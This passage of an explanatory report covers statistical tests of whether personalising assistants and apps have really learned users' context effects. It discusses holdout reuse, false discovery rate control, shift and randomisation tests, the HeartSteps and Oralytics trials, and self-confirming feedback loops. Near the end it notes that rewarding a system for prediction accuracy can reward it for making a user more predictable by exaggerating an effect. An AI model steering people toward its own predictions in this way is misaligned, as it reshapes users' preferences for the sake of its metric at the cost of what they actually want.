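| 1 point | 39,200 | 21 years |

The developer has stated a direction, so a one-sided test is also defensible. It would need about 309 choices in each context to detect a 10-point effect, but the developer would then have to treat even a large gap in the other direction as a failure. The test takes longer when choices are split unevenly between contexts. If the user is tired for only a tenth of their choices, detecting a 10-point effect of tiredness takes about 2,180 choices in total, or seven months, and longer if the user's mood drifts.

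Assuming that the original gap was correct could make the sample too small. For a 15-point effect, 174 choices in each context would be enough. But if Leo's true effect is 5 points, as the shrunken estimate suggests, a test of that size has only about a 15% chance of detecting it.

In practice, an assistant cannot confirm a 3-point effect in one person, because the test would take more than two years and the person's tastes might change in the meantime. The assistant should therefore not record such an effect as a fact about the user. At most, it can use a heavily shrunken estimate where a mistake would do little harm.

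A developer can still test the average effect across users. A hundred users like Leo would make 1,568 choices in each context in just over three days, though a longer period would be safer because the same weekend or news event might affect them all. An average effect that passes the test is a reasonable starting point for a new user, but it doesn't show that Leo has the effect. If the average effect fails, some users may still have strong effects in opposite directions.

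### Better prediction is not confirmation

Developers often check a personalised model by testing whether it predicts held-out choices better than a simpler one, which tests the model as a whole. Suppose a user is 40 points more likely to want a short answer when tired, and the other 29 recorded features have no effect. With 400 choices, allowing for tiredness reduces the squared error of the predictions by 0.04, while estimating all 30 effects adds about 0.02. The full model therefore predicts new choices better than a model without context, even though 29 of its 30 effects are false. The largest false effect will typically be estimated at about 11 points.

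The developer could instead remove one feature, refit the model and see whether its predictions get worse. This test is more specific but not very sensitive. For someone who picks each answer about half the time, knowing about a true 10-percentage-point effect lowers the squared error of the best possible prediction by only 1%, from 0.25 to 0.2475. The test also can't separate an effect of the evening from an effect of using a phone if the data doesn't record phone use. To confirm a particular effect, the developer has to estimate its direction and size in the new data.

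### When the held-out data are used again

Suppose Leo's evening effect fails on the held-out block, so the developer redefines "evening" to start at 8 p.m. and tests it on the same block. That block is no longer independent evidence, because the developer changed the definition in response to its results.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a classifier can score well on held-out data even when the labels are pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random yes/no label, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both the training and held-out data, but about 50% on fresh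 data. The held-out accuracy was inflated because the attributes had been chosen partly for their chance correlations with the held-out labels, and the classifier combined 500 of these small correlations.

Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data held back, would not solve this problem. Neither would the bootstrap, which resamples the data. Both would use the same data to select the attributes and then test the result.

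Their solution is a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The developer can explore the training data freely but can consult the held-out data only through a program. When the developer submits a quantity, such as the share of short answers in the evening, the program compares that quantity's values in the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training value. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree, which reveals little about the held-out data. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

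In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with a threshold of 4 percentage points. In a second experiment with 20 real signals, it still allowed the analyst to find a good classifier. Its guarantee can hold even when the number of questions grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as relatively few of them reveal overfitting.

One person's log is much too small for that guarantee. By the formula in the proof, answering 30 questions to within 10 points, allowing one correction and a 5% risk of error, would take about 1.2 million held-out choices. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with far less data, but that was still 10,000 held-out examples. The method therefore suits data pooled from many users. It also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source,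 so it does not protect against drift, and any confounding in the training data will also be in the held-out data.

Reusing test data has often done less harm in practice than the theory allows. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that when researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image collections, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. Differences between the old and new images explained most of the fall. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) likewise notes that popular benchmarks often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests. These findings are reassuring about large benchmarks, but a few hundred choices by one person leave much more room for chance.

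Developers can also limit what the learner finds out from each test. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that propose changes to a system and test them repeatedly on the same benchmark. Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only whether each change passed. The agent's later proposals can then depend on the benchmark only through the record of passes and failures, so REUSE divides an overall error allowance among all possible records. In 200-round experiments, the share of accepted changes that were not real improvements was 0% with REUSE and up to 20.7% with other methods. REUSE's final performance was almost as good as that of the best alternative.

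This scheme makes the test increasingly strict. Suppose an assistant used it for context effects, proposing one at a time with an overall error rate of 5%. The error allowance for the first test would be 1.25%. If two of the first nine effects passed, the allowance for the tenth would be about one in a million, and the gap needed to pass would be roughly twice as large as for the first. New data are better when the developer can wait for them.

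### A learner that never stops forming hypotheses

Using fresh data for every test avoids the problems of reusing data, but an assistant that tests a new idea every week will still accept many false ones. If it strictly limited the chance of accepting even one false idea, it would reject most real effects too.

A common compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false effects among those the assistant accepts. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) simulated 1,000 hypotheses at a time in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*. When 1% of the effects were real, testing each one at the 5% level gave a false discovery rate of 65%.

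The standard remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 30 features and a target rate of 5%, the assistant sorts the 30 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/30, the second with 0.05 × 2/30, and so on. It finds the last p-value below its limit and accepts that effect and all those earlier in the list. If the smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.003, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest were above 0.05, it would accept two effects, while the ordinary test would accept four. Maya's 14-point gap has a p-value of about 0.048, so it would fail unless nearly all the other features also had small p-values.

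This procedure needs all the p-values at once, and an assistant that keeps forming hypotheses never has a complete list. Rerunning the procedure as the list grows could also reverse earlier decisions. The simplest alternative is to divide a total allowance of 0.05 among all future tests, but the share for each new test keeps shrinking. In the simulations by Robertson and colleagues, this approach detected fewer than 20% of real effects.

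Alpha-investing lets the learner gain more allowance by making discoveries. Suppose an assistant has an allowance of 0.05 and risks 0.01 on its next test, which sets the p-value threshold at about 0.0099. If the effect fails the test, the allowance falls to 0.04. If it passes, the assistant keeps the 0.01 and gains another 0.05, for a total of 0.10. The allowance can grow because the method limits the share of discoveries that are false, and each discovery increases the total number of discoveries.

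The original version controls an error rate closely related to the false discovery rate. A later method, LORD++, controls the false discovery rate itself if the p-values for false effects are independent of all the others. Another method, SAFFRON, reduces the allowance only for tests whose evidence is clearly weak. In the simulations, it found more real effects than LORD++ when more than about 5% of the hypotheses were true, so it may offer little advantage to a learner whose hypotheses are mostly wrong.

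Independence is hard to achieve in tests on one person's log, because contexts such as "evening" and "tired" overlap and every test may use the same choices. Methods based on e-values don't require it. An e-value is like the amount a bettor ends up with after staking $1 against the claim that there is no effect. If the claim is true, that amount averages at most $1, so a large amount is evidence of an effect. With 30 hypotheses and a target rate of 10%, an effect would need an e-value of at least 300 to pass on its own.

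*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to AI systems that search for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models. Without any control, 40% to 95% of the patterns the systems reported were false, depending on the method. The researchers then reserved half of each system's questions for testing the patterns that the first half had suggested. This lowered the rate to about the 10% target, but the systems also found 36% fewer real patterns on average. An assistant that suggests context effects faces much the same task, though it looks for patterns in people rather than models.

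A developer may also want to check a test's results before all the data are in. Ordinary p-values are not valid under repeated checking, as the earlier simulations showed. Robertson and colleagues describe "anytime-valid" p-values, which stay valid whenever the developer decides to stop. With these, the developer can stop early to drop an effect that has no realistic chance of passing, or to accept a very large one.

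These methods do not identify which accepted effects are false. At a false discovery rate of 10%, an effect that only just passed is more likely to be false than one that passed easily. The methods also do not correct for confounding, because they take each p-value as given.

### Shifting the context in time

A negative control repeats an analysis with a change that should make the suspected effect disappear. For Priya, whose mood and tastes both drift, the developer could pair each day's rating with her mood from several days earlier or later. If these mismatched pairs are as strongly related as the same-day pairs, the same-day correlation is not good evidence that her mood on the day matters.

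Harris (2020) turned this into a formal test in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*. With 200 days of data, the developer could take the middle 162 days of ratings and line them up with the mood record in 39 positions, from 19 days early to 19 days late. The test detects a relationship only if the association is stronger at the true alignment than at all the others. If the two series are unrelated, the chance of a false detection is at most 1 in 20, however strongly each series drifts, provided one of them is stationary. A series is stationary if its overall statistical behaviour stays the same over time.

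Harris simulated pairs of series that each tended to stay in one state for several steps. The shift test found a relationship in only 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and detected 869 of 1,000 real ones.

Shuffling the days individually would not work, because it destroys the drift along with the relationship. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) measures how far this kind of shuffle miscalibrates the test. Shuffling is valid for the independent steps between readings, but not for the readings themselves.

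The shift test can fail in several ways. If Priya's moods last for weeks, shifting them by a day changes little, so the test may miss a real effect. It is also useless for "evening", because shifting a daily pattern by a whole day reproduces it exactly. A steady trend in both series would violate the assumption that one is stationary. And if a deadline makes Priya both anxious and impatient, her mood and choices are related on the same day, so the test can pass even though her mood does not affect her choices.

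The 5% limit also applies only if the developer chose the feature and the measure of association without looking at the data being tested. Otherwise a chance match can pass the test, which is why the placebo tests in the asylum study helped so little. A developer should therefore run the shift test on the reserved block, not on the log that suggested the effect.

### Randomising the context

A developer who controls a context feature can assign it at random. Suppose an app labels an answer "quick answer" or "summary", and a coin toss decides which label Leo sees each time. Nothing about Leo, his day or his device can then influence the label, so any remaining confounding is due to chance. Randomising the label separately for each choice also prevents slow changes in his tastes from favouring one label. The developer still needs 392 choices with each label to detect a 10-point effect.

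Random assignment also makes a very flexible test possible. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles, such as two job candidates, whose attributes a computer has drawn at random. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, used a conditional randomisation test to find out whether an attribute matters in any way. The researcher first computes some measure of how much the attribute seems to matter, which can come from a complicated machine learning model. Then the researcher draws new values of that attribute by the same random process, keeps people's choices and all the other attributes fixed, and computes the measure again. After doing this B times,

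p = (1 + number of redrawn measures at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

If the attribute doesn't matter, its real values are one more random draw, so the test is valid even if the machine learning model is wrong. A poor model only makes real effects harder to detect.

Ham and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which 1,396 Americans chose between hypothetical immigrants. The usual analysis, which averages over all the other attributes, showed no significant difference between immigrants from Mexico and from Europe (p = 0.27). The conditional randomisation test showed a significant difference (p = 0.042), partly because it accounted for interactions with other attributes, such as education. In a second experiment, the gender of candidates for Congress had no significant effect on average (p = 0.93), but the randomisation test gave a p-value of about 0.03. An average near zero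 can therefore hide effects that depend on other attributes. Neither p-value is far below 0.05, and researchers have some freedom in choosing the measure, so both results would benefit from replication.

The same method can test for effects of history. Ham and colleagues checked whether the profiles in one comparison affected the next choice, and whether people chose differently as they worked through the comparisons. They found no significant evidence of either effect in the two experiments. Their carry-over test looked only at the immediately preceding comparison, so it could easily have missed a slower influence.

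An assistant could apply this test to the labels in its app, because it knows the probability of each one, but not to Leo's tiredness, because nobody knows how likely he was to be tired at a given moment. The test doesn't show how large an effect is or which users have it. Randomisation can show that a label changes Leo's choices, but not whether it changes what he wants or only what he notices. It also doesn't correct for testing 30 labels and reporting only the best.

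### Does the effect carry over to new settings?

A person's later choices in the same app usually involve similar options, so an effect can pass a held-out test on those choices and fail when the options change. A transfer test checks for this by estimating the effect in one setting and testing it in another. For example, a developer could estimate Leo's evening effect from questions about work and test it on questions about travel.

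In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared two economic models with two "black-box" methods, which fit flexible patterns without assuming a theory. The data came from 44 groups of people who had said what guaranteed payment they valued as much as a gamble. When each method was trained and tested within the same group, both black boxes had lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The difference was small. The errors of prospect theory, the better economic model, averaged 1.06 times those of a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

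The methods' ranking changed when the researchers trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted to the new group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. A small advantage on held-out data from the same group therefore did not reliably predict how well a method would do on another group.

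The black boxes did worse mainly because the gambles were different, not because the people were new. Among thirty of the groups that had judged almost the same set of gambles, the two kinds of method transferred about equally well. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a decision tree trained only on an even chance of $10 or nothing, which people valued at $3. The tree would predict $3 for every gamble, including one that pays $20 a tenth of the time and $10 otherwise. An economic model fitted to the first gamble would predict about $10.80 for the new one, because it includes a rule for how prizes and probabilities affect value.

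The economic models' advantage also shrank when the researchers trained on three groups instead of one, so more varied data can partly make up for the lack of a theory. Liang cautions that researchers need more evidence on how widely the result applies. The result concerns gambles, and no comparable test exists for moods or for the framing of chatbot answers. Still, it suggests that developers should test a context effect on new kinds of options as well as on new days, particularly if they found it with a flexible model.

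A failed transfer test may mean that the original effect was false, or that it was real but narrower than the assistant thought. For example, Leo may want short answers in the evening only when the question is about work. A successful test is stronger evidence, but a confounder, such as Leo's use of his phone in the evening, may have transferred too.

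## How can one tell whether a personalising algorithm has learned anything?

A personalising algorithm tries out actions, records the results and favours whatever seems to work for each user. Over time it may settle into a consistent pattern, such as sending one person more reminders at home than elsewhere. Such a pattern can come from learning, but if the algorithm chooses its actions partly at random, it can also come from a run of lucky results.

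In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed a test to distinguish the two. The test compares a real trial with simulated reruns in which there was nothing to learn and, unlike held-out replication, needs no new data from users. They applied it to HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app that encourages people with stage 1 hypertension (the milder form of high blood pressure) to be more active.

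### The HeartSteps trial

The analysis covers the first 90 days of app use by 91 people, who had worn a Fitbit activity tracker without the app for a week beforehand. In the first week of use, the app sent activity suggestions at random, with a probability of 0.25. After that, an algorithm decided whether to send a suggestion five times a day, at times the user had chosen. It measured the result by the number of steps the user took in the next 30 minutes. It learned about each user separately, starting from estimates based on a pilot study.

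The algorithm assumed that a suggestion's benefit could depend on how many messages the user had recently received and on three yes/no context features:

- **Variation:** whether the user's step counts at that time of day had been more irregular than usual over the past week.
- **Location:** whether the user was somewhere other than home or work.
- **Engagement:** whether the user had viewed a relatively large number of the app's screens the day before.

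The designers expected all three to matter.

The algorithm chose its actions using a form of Thompson sampling, which takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. If there is a 70% chance that a suggestion would help, ordinary Thompson sampling sends it 70% of the time. HeartSteps changed this by requiring a suggestion's expected benefit to exceed an allowance for the burden of repeated messages, and by keeping the probability of sending between 0.2 and 0.8.

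Let p be the probability that the benefit exceeds the allowance. When p was 0.5 or less, the algorithm sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.2. Above that, the probability was

0.2 + 1.6 × (p − 0.5), up to a maximum of 0.8

So a p of 0.7 gave a probability of 0.52, and any p above 0.875 gave 0.8. The algorithm therefore kept trying the other option at least a fifth of the time, however confident it became.

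### Two scores for apparent learning

Let Δ be the algorithm's forecast of a suggestion's benefit minus the allowance for burden, all divided by the forecast's uncertainty. A positive Δ favours sending the suggestion. Ghosh and colleagues call a user's record "interesting" if these forecasts are unusually consistent, and they measure this consistency in two ways.

The first score is the share of a user's T decisions at which the forecast favoured sending:

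score 1 = (number of decisions with Δ > 0) / T

The second score concerns a context feature z, such as location. It is the share of decisions at which the forecast would be higher with the feature present than with it absent:

score 2 = (number of decisions with Δ(z = 1) > Δ(z = 0)) / T

A record counts as interesting if its score is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The researchers averaged the forecasts over one day for the first score and three days for the second, which made the scores more stable.

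Only the second score concerns context effects. A user with a first score of 1 might benefit from suggestions in every situation, and an app that always sent them would suit that user without learning anything about context.

Ghosh and colleagues expected scores to concentrate around 0.5 when there was no effect. But each forecast reuses nearly all the data behind the previous one, so an early run of luck can keep the forecasts on one side for a long time. A running total of fair coin tosses, counting heads as +1 and tails as −1, behaves similarly. Over a long series of tosses, the total has about a 41% chance of spending at least 90% of the time on the same side of zero. The HeartSteps algorithm is more complicated, but the coin example shows why a consistent forecast is weak evidence by itself.

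### Rerunning the trial with the effect removed

The test begins by fitting a model to each user's whole record. It has the same form as the algorithm's own model:

activity after a decision = usual activity + (benefit of a suggestion, if sent) + residual

Activity here is the logarithm of the step count, and the residual is whatever the model can't explain. Both the usual activity and the benefit can vary with context.

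The researchers then remove the effect they want to test. For the first score, they set the benefit of a suggestion to zero in every situation. For the second, they remove only the part of the benefit that depends on the feature being tested. In the test for location, for example, suggestions can still help, but they help equally everywhere.

Next, they run the algorithm again on this altered user. The recorded features stay as they were in the trial, except for the count of recent messages, which depends on what the algorithm sends. The residuals also stay the same, so an unexplained burst of walking on day 40 still happens on day 40. The algorithm draws its suggestions again, receives step counts from the altered model, and updates its forecasts each night.

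The researchers did this 500 times for each user. To judge one user, they counted how many reruns had a score at least as extreme as the user's real score. To judge the whole trial, they combined one rerun from each user into a "null trial", made 500 of these, and compared the number of interesting users in each with the number in the real trial.

The reruns confirm that interesting records can easily arise by chance. The paper shows two randomly chosen reruns for each of four users. Two of these eight reruns had scores beyond the cutoffs, 0.088 and 0.94, although the researchers had removed the effect that the score was meant to detect.

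### What survived

| Apparent lesson | Interesting users in the real trial | Null trials with at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| Sending is consistently better or consistently worse | 18 of 63 | About 20% |
| Sending is consistently better | 17 of 63 | None |
| Sending is consistently worse | 1 of 63 | All |
| The benefit depends on variation | 39 of 60 | None |
| The benefit depends on location | 7 of 12 | None |
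| The benefit depends on engagement | 4 of 43 | Nearly all |

The null trials reached similar totals, but with more users for whom sending looked consistently worse and fewer for whom it looked consistently better. The first row does not show this difference, so on its own it would suggest that the algorithm might have learned nothing about whether suggestions help. The allowance for burden may explain the difference, because it pushes forecasts below zero when suggestions have no benefit.

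Ghosh and colleagues split the total into two directions to refine the first result, which gave them another chance to find an effect. Even so, none of the 500 null trials had as many as 17 users for whom sending looked consistently better. The formula for randomisation tests in the last section then gives a p-value of about 0.002, which would remain small after a correction for testing three versions. The one-sided results also held when the researchers varied the cutoffs, but the combined result did not.

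The evidence for individual users was mixed. Of the 18 interesting users, 13 had scores that their own reruns rarely matched, while the other five had scores that could plausibly be due to chance. The analysis did not adjust for testing so many users. If "rarely" means less than 5% of the time, chance alone would produce about three such scores among 63 users, so most of the 13 probably reflect real effects.

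The result for variation is the strongest evidence that the algorithm learned a context effect. For most of the 39 users, it forecast a larger benefit when their recent step counts at that time of day had been steadier than usual. The result for location suggests a larger benefit at home or work, but it comes from only 12 people.

Engagement failed the test. About 20% of one user's reruns had scores at least as extreme as the user's actual score of 0.037, which had looked like a clear sign that suggestions worked better after days of little app use. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the designers reconsider how they defined engagement. Engagement may still matter, since a 90-day record may be too short to detect a modest effect.

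### What the test takes for granted

The reruns are reliable only if the fitted model is, and the model assumes that a suggestion's benefit in a given context stays the same throughout the trial. That may be wrong if people tire of the messages or their routines change. The trial ran from May 2019 to February 2021 (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*), so the pandemic may have disrupted some users' routines.

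For the first score, the researchers could have used a randomisation test like the one in the last section instead of the fitted model. They would have kept the real step counts and redrawn only the suggestions. This would not work for the second score, because removing the effect of location while leaving the rest of the benefit in place requires a model.

The reruns also hold fixed some things that suggestions could change. A successful suggestion might take someone out of the house or make their step counts more irregular, but the reruns keep their location and the variation in their step counts as recorded.

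Missing data are another problem. The researchers left out users with too few usable days, which removed 28 of the 91 users from the test of the first score and 79 from the test of location. The paper gives this minimum as 60% of days in one place and 25% in another. Some sensor data arrived late during the trial, so the real algorithm sometimes learned from estimates, while the reruns used the corrected data.

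Even a perfect model would not rule out confounding. Because the algorithm sent suggestions partly at random, the test can provide good evidence that they increased walking, but the algorithm did not randomise where users were. If people are at home when they have free time, and respond because they have free time, the algorithm will find a larger benefit at home, and the reruns won't rule this finding out. The algorithm could still use location to time its messages, but would be wrong about someone who works long hours from home.

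Later HeartSteps studies could help with some of these problems. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) builds a simulator that first learns ordinary activity patterns from about 1,500 people outside the trials, which might make reruns more realistic. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a trial with cardiac rehabilitation patients in which, twice a day, the app sends a suggestion with a fixed probability of 0.5. Because the probability is fixed, researchers can study the effects of suggestions without separating them from an algorithm's changing choices. The trial's researchers are using the data to prepare a learning algorithm for a forthcoming trial.

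### The same test on toothbrushing

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to Oralytics, an app that prompts dental patients to brush their teeth. The app's algorithm decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each person a prompt. Because this gave only 140 decisions per person, the designers used one model for everyone. The test could therefore show whether the algorithm had learned when prompts work in general, but not whether it had learned about individuals.

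The researchers examined 16 situations, defined by the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. For each, they altered the simulated participants so that prompts had no effect in that situation but nearly the same effects as before in the others. They then reran the trial 500 times, using data from 72 participants.

The algorithm seemed to have genuinely learned that prompts help in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly, has received few prompts and has not opened the app. It also seemed to have learned that prompts don't help in the morning for someone who brushes well, has received more prompts and has opened the app.

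The third situation was a morning with poor brushing, more prompts and no app use. The forecast benefit of a prompt rose during the trial, as if the algorithm were learning that prompts worked. But the reruns in which prompts had no such effect produced very similar forecasts, so the researchers attributed the pattern to chance.

The researchers' simulation used a different kind of model from the algorithm's, so it did not simply repeat the algorithm's assumptions. But it assumed that a prompt could never make someone brush less. When the researchers set the effect to zero for an average day, this assumption changed any negative effects on other days to zero but kept the positive ones. The "no effect" reruns could therefore contain a small average benefit, which weakens the finding that prompts were ineffective in the second situation.

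### Does the learning improve results?

An algorithm can pass the resampling test without helping anyone much. A randomised trial can test more directly whether it helps, by comparing it with simpler alternatives. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to receive messages chosen by a learning algorithm, messages chosen at random, messages based on an initial survey, or no messages. The analysis included the 7,711 who met the eligibility and data requirements.

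In the first month, the learning algorithm increased daily steps by 218 more than random messages did. In the second month, which was the main test, the difference was 147 steps and no longer statistically significant.

Beating random messages would not prove that the algorithm had learned context effects. It sent more messages about people's ability to exercise than the random method did, and more messages in the later of the two daily time slots. If those messages work better for most people, the algorithm could beat the random method without tailoring anything. A fairer comparison would give another group the same overall mix of messages without matching them to people or situations.

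Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, propose a test based on a similar comparison:

benefit of personalising = average result of the best personalised rule − average result of the best single action for everyone

The benefit of personalising can be zero even when context effects are real. If a suggestion adds 300 steps at home and 100 elsewhere, its effect depends on location, but sending it everywhere is still best unless the burden of an extra message outweighs 100 steps.

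Choosing the best rule and measuring its benefit on the same data would bring back the winner's curse. Li and Brunskill therefore choose the rule on one part of the data and measure its benefit on another, rotate the parts, and average the results over many random splits. Relying on one split is risky. In data from 647 patients with depression, a simple one-split test found a significant benefit from personalising treatment in 8% of random splits, while their method found no significant benefit.

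Personalising study prompts showed no significant benefit among 199,517 people taking online courses. The estimated gain in completion rates was 0.18 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.26. Personalising did help with joke recommendations, raising the average rating by about 0.13 points out of 5.

The test assumes independent records, so it suits data from large groups better than one person's log, which drifts over time. It also covers only the kinds of rule the researcher specifies, and has no formal guarantee when several actions are equally good on average. That can happen when opposite effects cancel out, which is also when personalising could matter most.

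## What happens when a system acts on a false context effect?

A false context effect does little harm while an assistant only stores it. Once the assistant acts on it, the user sees different answers, and the next month's log reflects that difference. The belief can then become self-confirming, because acting on it removes evidence that would test it or produces evidence that seems to support it.

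Such a loop can form in three ways. The assistant can lose evidence because it stops offering what it has classed as unwanted. The person can change, since months of short answers may create a taste for them. And the assistant's records can become contaminated when they include its own guesses and the behaviour it prompted as data.

### How evidence goes missing

Suppose long answers satisfy a user called Nadia 60% of the time, whatever her mood, and short answers 50%. The assistant already knows the figure for short answers. It has learned that she prefers long answers on ordinary days, but it keeps a separate record for days when her mood seems low. On those days it tries five long answers, and from then on it gives whichever kind has the better average.

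The assistant will abandon long answers on low-mood days if no more than two of the five satisfy her. The probability of that is

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 ≈ 32%

After that, Nadia gets only short answers when her mood is low. They satisfy her half the time, as the assistant predicts, so nothing in the log contradicts its belief that low moods put her off long answers. More low-mood days would add no evidence about long answers beyond the original five trials.

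The system can still abandon long answers after those trials if a run of bad luck pulls their average below 50%. If successes are ahead of failures by k, the chance that failures ever take the lead is (0.4/0.6)ᵏ⁺¹. Including these later cases raises the total chance of abandoning long answers from 32% to about 53%.

The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. Suppose long answers satisfy another user, Ben, only 40% of the time, whatever his mood. There is a 32% chance that at least three of the first five he gets on low-mood days will satisfy him. If so, the assistant will wrongly infer that low moods make him want long answers. It will then give him more of them, and most will fail. On average, after about 13 more, the success rate of long answers on those days will fall below 50%.

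Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that this asymmetry, known as the hot stove effect, can arise even if the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. In one example, an option's true average payoff is zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first results were good on average, but only once more if they were bad. The learner's final average is below zero about 59% of the time, because ten more trials dilute good early luck more than one more trial dilutes bad early luck. The bias fades as trials accumulate, but a log may never contain enough trials from someone's rare moods for that to happen.

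Economists would recognise Nadia's situation. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes games in which every player acts sensibly given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. Their beliefs about what would happen if someone acted differently can still be wrong, and nobody ever observes anything that contradicts them.

In a later paper, *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009), the same economists compare two errors in government policy. A government that adopts a bad policy because of a false belief will eventually see it fail, as the assistant does with Ben, but one that rejects a good policy for the same reason gets no new data, as with Nadia. They add that the first error can still be worse when decision makers are patient. Caution makes the second error more likely, as *Self-Confirming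 Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that poorer feedback and greater aversion to risk both allow more false beliefs to survive.

Researchers who study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, call the same failure incomplete learning. Rothschild connected these problems to pricing in 1974. A seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price can settle on the wrong price and stay there. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) recounts that McLennan then showed this can happen even when the seller can charge any price within a range.

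Keskin and Zeevi's remedy forces the seller away from the price that currently looks best. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) applies the idea to a retailer that has stopped bidding for online adverts and so gets no clicks to learn from. In its model, a single positive bid supplies the missing information. Nadia's assistant would need many more trials, because one satisfied or dissatisfied reaction is weak evidence.

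### When a learner that never explores gets stuck

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, proved when this kind of trap exists. The learner must have a "decoy", a false account of the payoffs that makes the wrong option look best but correctly predicts how that option performs. "Long answers satisfy Nadia 40% of the time on low-mood days" is a decoy because it makes short answers look best, and her responses to short answers never contradict it.

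A learner that always picks the apparent best option has some chance of choosing wrongly forever if a decoy exists, though that chance can be very small. Without a decoy, the problem is so easy that any reasonable method succeeds. The proof is complete for finite sets of possible payoffs and extends partly to infinite ones.

Recording context can help or hurt a learner. Slivkins and colleagues show that a learner can succeed without deliberate exploration when payoffs follow a linear formula and contexts are varied enough, because what it learns in one context carries over to others. When the model assumes only that similar contexts have similar payoffs, a learner that doesn't deliberately explore fails in almost every case. An assistant that keeps a separate record for each mood loses the advantage of the linear formula, because it doesn't apply what it learns in one mood to the others.

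Shrinkage can help the assistant keep learning. Suppose it starts from Nadia's 60% on ordinary days and assumes, as it did for Leo, that context effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. Two successes in five trials would lower its estimate for low-mood days only to 59%, and five failures would lower it to 57%. It would therefore keep giving her long answers and learning from the results. But shrinkage also makes the assistant slower to detect a real effect. If long answers satisfied her only 30% of the time on low-mood days, it would have to give her 40 to 50 of them before its estimate fell below 50%.

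### How people change

So far Nadia's tastes have stayed the same. But after months of short answers on bad days, she may start asking narrower questions or lose the habit of reading further. The assistant's belief would then become true because the assistant acted on it.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses predictions that change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, its use shifts the data, and they have to fit it again.

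One of the examples in Perdomo and colleagues' paper is a coin whose bias depends on a two-valued feature and on the model's own prediction. It translates directly into a context effect. Let g be the evening effect a user would have without the assistant, and G the effect the assistant currently believes in. Suppose that acting on the belief creates an extra effect of ε times G. The next batch of data will then show an effect of

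g + εG

If the developer retrains the model on each new batch, the estimate settles at g/(1 − ε). With a true effect g of 3 points and an ε of 0.4, the estimate is 5 points. The model then fits its data perfectly and further retraining doesn't change the estimate, even though the assistant itself caused two of the five points.

A developer who minimized prediction error, allowing for the model's influence, would set the effect to g/(1 − 2ε), or 15 points. Exaggerating the effect makes the user's choices more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Rewarding a system for good predictions can therefore reward it for making someone more predictable.

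If an effect is entirely false, g is zero, and in this model a 14-point error would shrink to 5.6 points after one round of retraining, then to 2.2 and 0.9. But this assumes the assistant responds in proportion to its estimate, and real systems often use cut-offs. Suppose an assistant ignores effects below 7 points and otherwise gives short answers every evening. If a few months of this make the user 10 points more likely to want short answers in the evening, the false 14-point effect becomes a real 10-point one. That is still above the cut-off, so the assistant keeps giving short answers. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down under some conditions on how it measures error, provided that small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data, which is not the case with a cut-off.

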